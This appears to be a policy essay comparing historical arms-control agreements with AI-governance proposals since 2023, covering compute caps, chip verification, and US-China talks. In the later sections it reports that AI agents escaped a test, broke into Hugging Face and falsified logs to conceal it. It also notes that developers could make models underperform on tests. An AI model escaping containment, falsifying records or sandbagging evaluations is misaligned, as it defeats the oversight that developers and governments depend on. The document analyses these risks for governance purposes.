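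*Seismograph Diplomacy* reports that the United States presented the network to host countries as basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. This was only partly misleading, because the equipment was useful for research, but such secrecy could easily damage trust in the experts who later have to run a shared verification system.

By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, but the superpowers kept testing. All the nuclear powers together carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after 1963.

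The technical work continued although no treaty was close. In 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from many countries designed a system for exchanging and analysing data. They tested it in worldwide trials, the first in 1984. In *The GSE Story*, a lecture on the origins of the treaty's verification system, Console (2025) includes these trials among the steps towards the present monitoring network.

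Formal negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban began in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. Negotiators finished the text in 1996. The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, about as many as the experts chose in 1958. Only 50 of them report continuously, but those 50 detect smaller events than anyone in 1960 expected all 170 to detect.

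The nuclear test ban negotiations strongly support Dafoe's view, because the capacity outlived the plans. The magnitude limit proposed in 1960 would have been a mistake, but the seismographs and the people who could read them were useful for decades. For most of that time, however, a lack of equipment or expertise was not what held up a treaty. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not.

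### Ideas of 1960 and the agreements of 1972

The nuclear arms agreements of 1972 grew out of a theory from around 1960. American strategists such as the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies could make war less likely, without disarming or trusting each other, by limiting the weapons that tempt either side to strike first.

The most surprising implication was that defences could be dangerous. Suppose a surprise attack by country A would destroy all but 100 of country B's missiles. Without defences, A would expect those 100 to destroy its cities, so it would not attack. If A could shoot down 95 of them, some of its leaders might think an attack was worth the risk. B would foresee this and build more missiles, or feel pressure to fire first in a crisis.

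In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that an American epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs about how a problem works, played a key role in creating an international understanding of arms control. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on the experts' theories and models.

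The Soviet leadership at first resisted limits on missile defences. When Americans pressed Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin to accept them in 1967, he replied that defence was moral. President Johnson was about to announce arms talks in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, so negotiations began only in late 1969. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences, and an Interim Agreement that froze their long-range missile launchers at roughly equal numbers. Cameron (2020, *Daedalus*) finds that both agreements fitted Schelling's vision well.

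The experts had prepared a reason for these treaties and people who could explain it, but no one had drafted the treaties in 1960. Negotiators worked out the numbers themselves. They left a large gap by limiting launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries then added warheads. Spy satellites, which the two governments had developed for their own purposes, let each count the other's launchers without inspectors.

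Adler's account probably gives the experts too much credit if read as the whole explanation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration had several aims in negotiating the missile-defence treaty, including stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union. A president who wanted an advantage could sign a treaty that experts supported because they wanted stability. This makes the experts' influence hard to measure, but it also suggests that a good idea can succeed even if not everyone is persuaded by it.

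The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, took much less preparation. Britain proposed in August 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and governments signed a complete ban less than four years later. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969. Military planners doubted that biological weapons were of much use in battle, and the nuclear powers had other ways to deter an attack, which fits the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that great powers give up weapons when they have a substitute.

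The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. An early draft could have provided for inspectors, but the governments that had to sign it would probably have removed that provision, and nobody had spent decades working out what inspectors should look for in a laboratory.

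### A treaty against what the experts thought inevitable

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a difficult case for the view that a plan needs accurate forecasts. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at Longview Philanthropy, cites Moeed Yusuf's survey of classified and academic studies from 1949 to 1964. An overwhelming majority concluded that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread to more countries. Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country so far able to build the bomb had done so.

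In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave President Kennedy a list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China and Israel had acquired them by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. A month after receiving the list, Kennedy publicly warned of a larger number, saying that 15 to 25 countries might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

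The forecasts may have been wrong partly because people acted on them. The United States and the Soviet Union both disliked the prospect of twenty nuclear powers, and from 1965 they negotiated seriously to prevent it. The forecasts could still have been right about what would have happened without a treaty. But Robichaud thinks most governments decided that the bomb was not worth having, and many had American or Soviet protection. If so, the forecasters misunderstood what governments wanted, and the treaty did less to keep the number of nuclear powers low.

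Ireland proposed the main bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1958, years before negotiations on the treaty began. Under the proposal, countries with nuclear weapons would not pass them on, and other countries would not acquire them. The UN General Assembly endorsed this in a 1961 resolution. The bargain did not depend on how many countries had nuclear weapons. The treaty could also assign inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed.

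The text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak, though. France and China refused to join at first, as did several countries with weapons programmes. Most of the enforcement came later. After India's nuclear test, exporters agreed on a list of nuclear items they would export only under inspection, and the discovery of a secret Iraqi programme in 1991 led the IAEA to write stricter rules, which are still voluntary. The agreement therefore developed in stages that its drafters had not planned. That is encouraging for anyone who would start an AI agreement with modest rules, provided the early violations are not catastrophic.

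### Familiar problems and old texts

| Agreement | Work began | Prepared beforehand | What survived | What negotiators improvised | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods, 1944 | 1941 | Rival drafts, and economists with similar views | Most of White's fund and bank | Quotas and legal wording | American money and agreement among experts |
| United Nations, 1945 | 1942 | American draft charters | The main organs and great-power privileges | The reach of the veto, and rules on self-defence and colonies | The wartime alliance |
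| Partial test ban, 1963 | 1958 | Detection studies and a short draft | Almost the whole draft | Very little | The Cuban missile crisis, and setting inspections aside |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 1958 | A UN resolution and an existing inspectorate | The basic bargain | Export controls and stricter inspections, after signature | A shared superpower interest |
| Missile agreements, 1972 | About 1960 | A theory of stability, and satellites | Limits on defences | Numbers of launchers | Rough equality and several American aims |
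| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 1968 | A British proposal | The ban | Complaints to the Security Council in place of inspectors | Low military value |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 1958 | Seismology, trained people and trials | The monitoring methods | Most of the treaty text | The end of the Cold War |

The detailed texts that succeeded were all fairly new at the time. White's first outline was less than three years old when delegates met at Bretton Woods, and the partial test ban draft was less than a year old. Only methods, bodies of experts, and ideas that fit in a sentence or two lasted ten years or more. This is roughly what Dafoe would predict, and it also supports drafting once an agreement looks possible within a few years. Seven agreements are too few to show how far ahead a detailed text can usefully be drafted.

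Most of the successful planners also worked on problems that governments already knew well. Keynes thought the world had tried every wrong approach to money between the wars. White could use an existing American stabilisation fund and a 1936 currency agreement as models. By 1996, seismologists had decades of real explosions to study. The missile agreements are a partial exception, since no one had experience of nuclear war, but officials could at least count the missiles.

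Familiarity with a subject is not enough, since the planners who wanted to put aviation under international control knew aviation well and still failed. But familiarity does suggest which parts of an AI agreement are worth drafting early. Governments have long experience of counting equipment, reporting accidents and resolving disputes over inspections, but very little of deciding when an AI system has become too dangerous to train further. An early text on that last point is therefore more likely to resemble the magnitude limit of 1960.

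### The plans that failed

The table includes only agreements that were reached, seven in all, which makes preparation look more successful than it was. Historians write at length about the origins of the IMF because it was created, but a draft that no government adopted may survive only as a memorandum in an archive.

The bias could be large. Suppose planners prepared 100 agreements and governments signed 10. If historians studied all 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, a reader would find 19 cases and conclude that preparation worked more than half the time, when the true rate was 10 percent.

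Some failed plans did leave a record. The governments that created the IMF also prepared an International Trade Organization. Its planners had much the same experience of the 1930s as White, and they had years to draft it. More than fifty countries signed its charter in Havana in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it, and Truman's administration stopped seeking approval in 1950. Instead, a temporary tariff agreement that governments had meant to place under the new organisation governed world trade for almost half a century.

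A fairer test would start with proposals and trace what happened to them. In 1962 the new disarmament committee in Geneva received a Soviet draft treaty for general and complete disarmament, an American outline for the same purpose, and the two Western drafts on nuclear tests. Governments adopted only the shortest of the four, which was the one that required no inspections.

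## How plans for controlling AI have aged since 2020

In 2020, Dafoe predicted that a blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail. Governments have adopted none of the blueprints published since then, but they would probably have ignored even a perfect one, so a fairer test is whether a government could still use one of these plans in late 2026. Most of the plans are only about three years old, so this is a mild test of a claim about "many years".

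### What the proposals assumed

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), signed by three of the company's leaders, called for something like the IAEA to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. Companies would adopt parts of this voluntarily, and governments would follow. Smaller models, including open-source ones, would be exempt.

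That October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block everyone else's training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023), published the same month, argued that this cap would let the laboratory do research without being drawn into a race. In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) set out a fourteen-article draft treaty to implement the cap. The MIRI draft followed two years later.

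| Proposal | Control point | Leading developers | Main danger | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Compute and energy use | A growing number of projects | Superintelligence, conceivable within ten years | Companies begin and governments follow |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | Large training runs, and later the chip supply | A handful of American companies | General systems that become dangerous during training | Set aside |
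| Miotti, November 2023 | Training compute and stocks of advanced chips | A few companies | Human-level AI or beyond, through misuse or loss of control | Growing interest among experts and officials |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | AI chips and research | American and Chinese developers | Superintelligence | Absent, but possible once leaders understand the danger |

The assumptions about who matters have held up fairly well. American companies still lead, but China is closer than one would expect from a plan written around a handful of American firms. In July 2026, Finke estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind. Any agreement would have to include both the United States and China, as Hausenloy and colleagues recognised when they suggested that the two countries could champion their consortium. Private companies still build the leading systems, whereas Dafoe had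 been thinking particularly of military competition.

Advanced chips have remained important too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 125 in three years. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than a hundred organisations, and probably about thirty, could gather enough compute for a leading model. Anyone who wants to join that group now needs far more chips than they would have needed then.

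The 2023 proposals were too hopeful about politics or avoided the subject. The Chatham House study found that most governance efforts in 2026 still stopped well short of binding limits, which roughly matches the first step OpenAI proposed without the second. Scher and colleagues were right that governments in 2025 were not ready for a halt, but nobody has yet tested their belief that better-informed leaders would agree to one.

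### A fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP

The two proposals from late 2023 and the 2025 draft all put their ban at 10^24 FLOP, although developers were learning to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = starting compute / r^t

The table assumes that in late 2023 a developer needed 10^24 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous ability. It shows how much compute the same ability would take three years later if that requirement fell at different rates. It also shows how long the training run would last on one H100 and on sixteen, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. As in that draft, the chips are assumed to run at half their peak speed in a low-precision format.

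| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 32 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days | 14 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 days | 8 weeks |
| Sixteenfold | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 4 hours | 3 days |

At the threefold rate, the run would still need approval under the MIRI draft, which covers everything above 10^22 FLOP. At the sixfold rate, anyone could carry it out without telling the inspectors. At the sixteenfold rate, it would also fall below the lower threshold in Miotti's treaty, 10^21 FLOP, above which developers must show that they follow safety rules. This lower threshold rose tenfold between the two drafts, although better algorithms were a reason to reduce it.

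The ban also became looser. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 could achieve what took nine times as much compute in late 2023. Over the same two years, the largest runs grew about 25-fold, so the limit fell further below the compute companies were using and became harder to accept.

### How fast the compute needed is falling

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI. The study covered the main phase of training for models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives its result more exactly as 2.83-fold a year, or a halving every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2024 research for a range of two- to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, lists similar figures of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of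 Anthropic, and about threefold from a study of open models by Gundlach and others. Amodei's figure was a guess, so its agreement with the others is weaker evidence than it looks.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed this relationship:

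capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is how good the developer's methods are. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family share a recipe but differ in size. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. However, using k from only the newest Llama family gives a factor of about twenty, and using either of the older two gives four or five. The full range runs from no improvement to a factor of fifty.

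The sixteenfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers only 2023 to 2025 and includes the further training that developers do after the main run. For each level of capability, the post draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope is sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average gives sixtyfold. The post's forecast for the following year is about twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Three years at twofold would reduce the compute needed to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and three years at 200-fold would reduce it to 1.3 × 10^17. A commenter on the full version of the post thought it overestimated progress in algorithms, but found a yearly fall of 16- to 26-fold in the cost of reaching a given test score reasonable or slightly high.

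These estimates are too far apart to support a reliable schedule of future limits. Small developers may also benefit less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scale. If so, someone with sixteen chips gains less than the table implies, and a worldwide cap might itself slow progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In that case, a ban on algorithm research would miss the main cause unless it also covered data, as the MIRI draft does.

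### The drafters' answers

Miotti's treaty states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. At the sixfold annual rate, the limit would be six times too high by each yearly meeting. The MIRI draft lets its technical body act faster, but keeping up with the sixteenfold rate would mean cutting the limit by about a fifth every month.

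Scher and colleagues note that lowering the training limit also means that the size of cluster governments must monitor shrinks at the same rate. Even if the training limit fell by only a factor of three each year, their cluster limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, so inspectors would soon have to monitor individual computers.

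This is why the 2025 draft restricts research, which Miotti's treaty does not. Finke points out that a cap on compute alone would not pause AI development, since data and algorithms would keep improving. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would still add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. As a rough estimate, a cap without research restrictions might therefore slow progress by a little under half, though the figure for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

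The research restrictions could also become outdated, because inspectors can enforce them only while few people have the necessary skills. If AI systems did much of the research, interviews and whistleblowers would reveal less. Inspectors would have to work out what the systems were doing on the chips, which is the harder kind of verification.

Controlling chips has aged better, because a register of chips is useful whatever the training limit is. But chip controls can't stop an old capability from spreading for long, because it gets cheaper to reproduce. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, that cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year, so a training run that cost $1 million would cost about $17,000 three years later. A register of large clusters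 would still show who could build the most advanced model, but not who could reproduce one from three years ago.

OpenAI had suggested another approach in 2023, in which the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, with the backing of a new international organisation. Better algorithms would not make such a rule obsolete, because it limits capability itself. However, developers can measure capability only after at least some training, and they could make a model underperform on the tests.

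### Models in use and models anyone can download

All three compute caps apply to developing a model. Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models do more computation before they answer. Ho and colleagues report that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model of this kind. They also find that capabilities have grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024, although their method often detects accelerations in simulated data that contains none.

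Under a cap on training, country B in the earlier example could still use its 20,000 H100s to spend about 250 times 10^24 FLOP a year on running existing models. It could also use a strong existing model to write training data for a small new one. Ho and colleagues leave out models that learned from larger ones in this way, because the compute in their final training run explains too little of how they became capable. Scher and colleagues anticipated the shift toward inference and listed it among the changes that could undermine their agreement.

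Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make delay riskier. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers release many of their models this way, so if Finke's figure is right, the best downloadable models are probably less than a year behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that appeared in a leading model just after one of Miotti's annual meetings could be available to everyone before the next.

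Miotti's treaty would also ban the possession and use of any system above its limit. Governments could no longer enforce that ban, because people have already downloaded many such models. The MIRI draft limits only further training of these models. This is a sensible adjustment, but it means that a treaty signed today would permit much more than one signed in 2023.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

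When agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the models had already finished training. An inspector who checked only whether OpenAI's chips were training a new model or running an existing one would have seen a permitted use.

A cap adopted in 2023 might have prevented the incident by stopping OpenAI from building such capable models, but one adopted afterward would leave those models in use, however low it was set. The models were also well short of the superintelligence that most of these plans were meant to prevent. In 2023 OpenAI judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies, which was reasonable for a chatbot but a poor guide to the risks of hundreds of agents that could act on their own.

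Other parts of the same plans would have been more useful. OpenAI's proposed agency could have set security standards for the test. The laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues described would have kept its systems off the internet. Miotti's treaty would have had governments rehearse stopping a training run or withdrawing access to a model, and set up a hotline for warnings. In 2023 these measures were secondary to the cap, but they deal directly with what happened. Since the agents escaped during a test, an agency that orders more safety tests should also specify how testers isolate the systems.

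Supporters of a halt can still cite the incident as evidence for their broader argument that developers cannot reliably control what they build, but it is weaker evidence that training compute should be the main thing to limit.

### Which parts last

Exact limits on compute become outdated fastest, followed closely by definitions that separate training from use. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP chosen in 2020 would have to be lowered to about 1.4 × 10^21 in 2026 to be equally strict at the threefold rate, and to about 2 × 10^19 at the sixfold rate. Dafoe was right about this, and three years were enough to cause serious problems.

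The choice of participants and the focus on chips have lasted much better, as have procedures for reporting incidents and revising rules. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, would commit member countries to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and restricting supplies to countries that stay outside. Little of this has gone out of date, but the proposal leaves open how strict the regulation should be and how anyone would check it. Plans tend to last best where they are least specific, so their durability only partly supports drafting early.

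Dafoe's prediction looks too strong if it means that nothing in an early plan will be usable. A government that took up Miotti's treaty now could keep most of the articles on emergencies, warnings and whistleblowers, but it would have to rewrite Article II, which contains the ban.

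## What preparation takes and what it has achieved by 2026

Procedures for inspection and reporting have stayed useful longer than exact limits on compute, but they still require building tools and training people. In September 2026 the United States and China opened an official dialogue on AI risks, which is a first chance to see how much of this preparation was ready and whether the two governments used it.

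### Finding the chips

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon governments could use the main verification methods. They assumed the cheat would be a skilled, well-funded government, so a method they doubt might still catch a careless company.

Suppose again that country B declares 20,000 H100s in three data centres. Besides counting the chips and installing cameras, country A's inspectors could match each serial number to the manufacturer's sales records and return without warning to recount some of the racks. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments let each other's inspectors in. But the inspectors would only check what B has declared, so A must also track chips from the factory.

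Export controls help with this, according to Scher and Thiergart, because they concentrate chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. Over time, the controls may have the opposite effect. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because they were trying to build their own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought the companies were probably many years behind, but if they catch up, foreign factory records will show much less about how many chips China has.

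Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, and servers in other places can narrow this down. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away.

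This method reveals only a rough location, and no inspector has to enter the building. Its weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer from the declared address. Engineers would therefore first have to make the chips harder to tamper with. They would also have to build the feature into new chips or add a second processor to old ones.

### Checking what the chips do

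B could keep a register of everything its chips do and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. B's 20,000 chips supply about 175 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.4 percent.

A could test the register by repeating a random sample of the jobs. Suppose B records 100,000 jobs of equal size and disguises the forbidden run as 400 of them. If repeating a job always exposes a false entry, the chance of catching B after n repeats is about:

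1 − 0.996^n

That gives 33 percent for 100 repeats, 87 percent for 500 and 98 percent for 1,000. Repeating 1,000 jobs would take one percent of B's computing, or about 200 chips working all year.

This is encouraging, but those 200 chips have to be in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak B's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The register could also be false without B's knowledge. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs.

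Power readings alone are poor evidence, but Scher and Thiergart think they might work better if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each kind of job looks like.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. B would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. To answer users, a group only has to send text. A group producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, needs 0.4 megabytes a second. But groups that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights and two bytes per correction, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. Even with ten times the bandwidth needed for text, each exchange would take about 14 hours, and an ordinary training run needs many thousands of them.

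However, developers are learning to train with less communication. If they exchanged corrections only once every 100 steps and compressed them 100-fold, the delay would average five seconds a step. A group of 128 H100s could also work alone, finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months at 40 percent of peak speed. To enforce the cap in the MIRI draft, inspectors would need to keep groups of chips much smaller or add another check.

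A tamper-proof processor beside each chip could provide that check by saving snapshots of the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version needed less than two years of work. If they were right, a well-funded team that started in 2024 could have had it ready by the end of 2026, though fitting it to existing chips would take longer.

A might also want to test B's models. Both countries would approve the test program, which would then run in a sealed part of a chip, so that A never saw the weights and B couldn't change the results. A would also check that the tested model was the one B was using. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a government. A worse problem is that researchers still can't reliably measure many of the properties A would care about.

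### Looking for undeclared projects

B's 20,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, so A's intelligence services have a fair chance of finding the buildings. The eighty chips that could complete a forbidden run in a year draw about 56 kilowatts, about as much as fifty American homes. A would more likely discover them through a suspicious purchase or an intercepted message than through a satellite image.

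People who work on a secret project can also reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because they can expose many kinds of violation. If, for example, each member of a project had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 98 percent with 200 members and 18 percent with ten. Exposure could be much less likely if the government punished informers' families or if AI systems replaced some of the staff.

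| Method | When governments could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Immediately | Foreign inspectors need access to data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Immediately | People may be too frightened to talk |
| Limits on connections | Soon, with small changes to existing technology | Training methods that need less communication |
| Secure tests of models | Basic versions soon | Insecure chips and unreliable tests |
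| Processors beside chips | One version after up to two years of work, plus installation | A government might defeat the protection |
| Chips that report their location | After better protection against tampering | Theft of the secret key |
| Repeating declared jobs | After both countries have a data centre they trust | Neither may trust any data centre |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, provided they were motivated enough and gave inspectors some access.

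Their list of projects to start early includes trusted data centres, tracking of existing chips, and protection of model weights against theft. These would be useful under almost any agreement, as seismographs were for a test ban. The list also includes chips that can run models but not train them, which now look like a lower priority because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained and could presumably have run on such chips.

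### Inspectors and testing bodies

An agency needs about ten inspectors to keep two on duty at a data centre day and night, allowing for shifts and holidays. If an agreement covered a hundred sites in the United States and a hundred in China, the agency would need about 2,000 inspectors, compared with a total staff of about 2,500 at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The first government AI safety bodies were much smaller. The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 out of a task force with £100 million, and the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for an American counterpart in 2024. Neither initially had a legal right to examine models before release, so both depended on developers' consent. China had no single equivalent, but in early 2025 several Chinese institutions formed a joint association to represent the country abroad.

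These bodies mainly test models, which is useful practice for part of an inspector's job. Early in November 2026 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The testing bodies could contribute to that exchange. They have had much less reason to practise other parts of the job, such as counting another country's chips or questioning its engineers.

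People who understand both AI and diplomacy are probably scarce, though there seems to be no good count of them. Governments can partly make up for any shortage by sending engineers and diplomats together. Governments also have to agree with each other on what the talks are for, which the two sides had not done before the 1958 test-ban conference.

American companies have begun to build some capacity of their own. On 29 September 2026 six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on controlling advanced AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they met officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates:

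- By 31 December 2026, companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how they will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for these controls. They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review whether they are keeping the accord.

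If the companies keep to these dates, basic controls will have taken about four months to set up. Auditors who know a company's systems could later help verify a treaty. But the published dates don't include any requirement for companies to tell the government about an incident, and the government would need that information before it could warn China.

### Panels and unofficial talks

Scientific panels can give governments a common account of the evidence. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, and thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated people to its advisory panel. That August the UN General Assembly created another scientific panel, with forty members. Even if governments accept a panel's findings about what AI systems can do, they may still disagree about how much risk to tolerate.

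Unofficial talks can go further because the participants don't commit anyone. These talks include the long series between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At a Dialogues meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This was easier to agree on because nobody had to decide how an inspector would test for it.

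Participants in both kinds of meeting also get to know their counterparts. This is useful, but hard to measure until an official calls one of the participants for help.

### How experts gain and lose a hearing

An expert can earn credibility by being right about things that other people can check. Suppose a minister thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist, and that half of a reliable adviser's alarms are justified, compared with 5 percent of an alarmist's. After one justified alarm, she should be about 91 percent confident that the adviser is reliable. If the first alarm is false instead, her confidence should fall to about 34 percent, and after a second false alarm to about 22 percent.

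People who warn about catastrophes can lose credibility even when they are right. If they give an event a 10 percent chance, it usually won't happen, and a government that acts on the warning may prevent it. An adviser can protect herself by giving probabilities and by making smaller predictions that can be tested within a year. Exaggerating the risk would hurt her credibility more, because colleagues who privately think it is lower may stop defending her. Still, an expert can be badly wrong and keep his influence if nobody can check his reasoning, as General Groves did with his forecasts of the Soviet bomb.

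Access also depends on which officials end up in charge. Bessent leads relations with China for the American government, and he set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in trade talks, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That November, his department, the Treasury, also helped write a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. An expert who had spent ten years getting to know arms-control diplomats could easily have found the Treasury running the talks. This is a reason to get to know officials in several departments, although it leaves less time for each.

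Public campaigning can pressure leaders who would ignore a private adviser, but it can also associate a warning with demands its author never made. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He asked AI researchers to change course. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump had declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. If his staff associated an adviser with a ban, she would probably lose access to them, however careful her own wording had been.

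Supporters of two public appeals that year, the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and September's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, faced the same trade-off. It isn't clear that either appeal affected what the United States and China discussed that autumn.

### The agreement of 25 September

Bessent and He discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism. The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

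On 25 September the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. At the earlier talks, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, a category that is still vague.

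Observers suggested different thresholds in their interviews with VOA. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. They would lead to different warnings:

| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
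|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | Report | Probably no report |
| An agent enters a government health data portal in Australia | No report | Probably no report |
| American agents enter the computers of a Chinese power grid but damage nothing | Report | No report |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a Chinese hospital | Report | Report |

The harm threshold would produce fewer messages, but it would leave out the power grid, where a warning could matter most. China might discover an intrusion there and take it for preparation for war. Christopher LaRoche wrote of a similar case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, The Straits Times reports, and said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

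Both thresholds depend on the domestic reporting duties that Triolo thought the two countries would need first. He also thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Even a company that wants to report an incident may be slow to find out about it. OpenAI says it took about a week to establish that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The governments would therefore need a rule for early warnings that might prove wrong.

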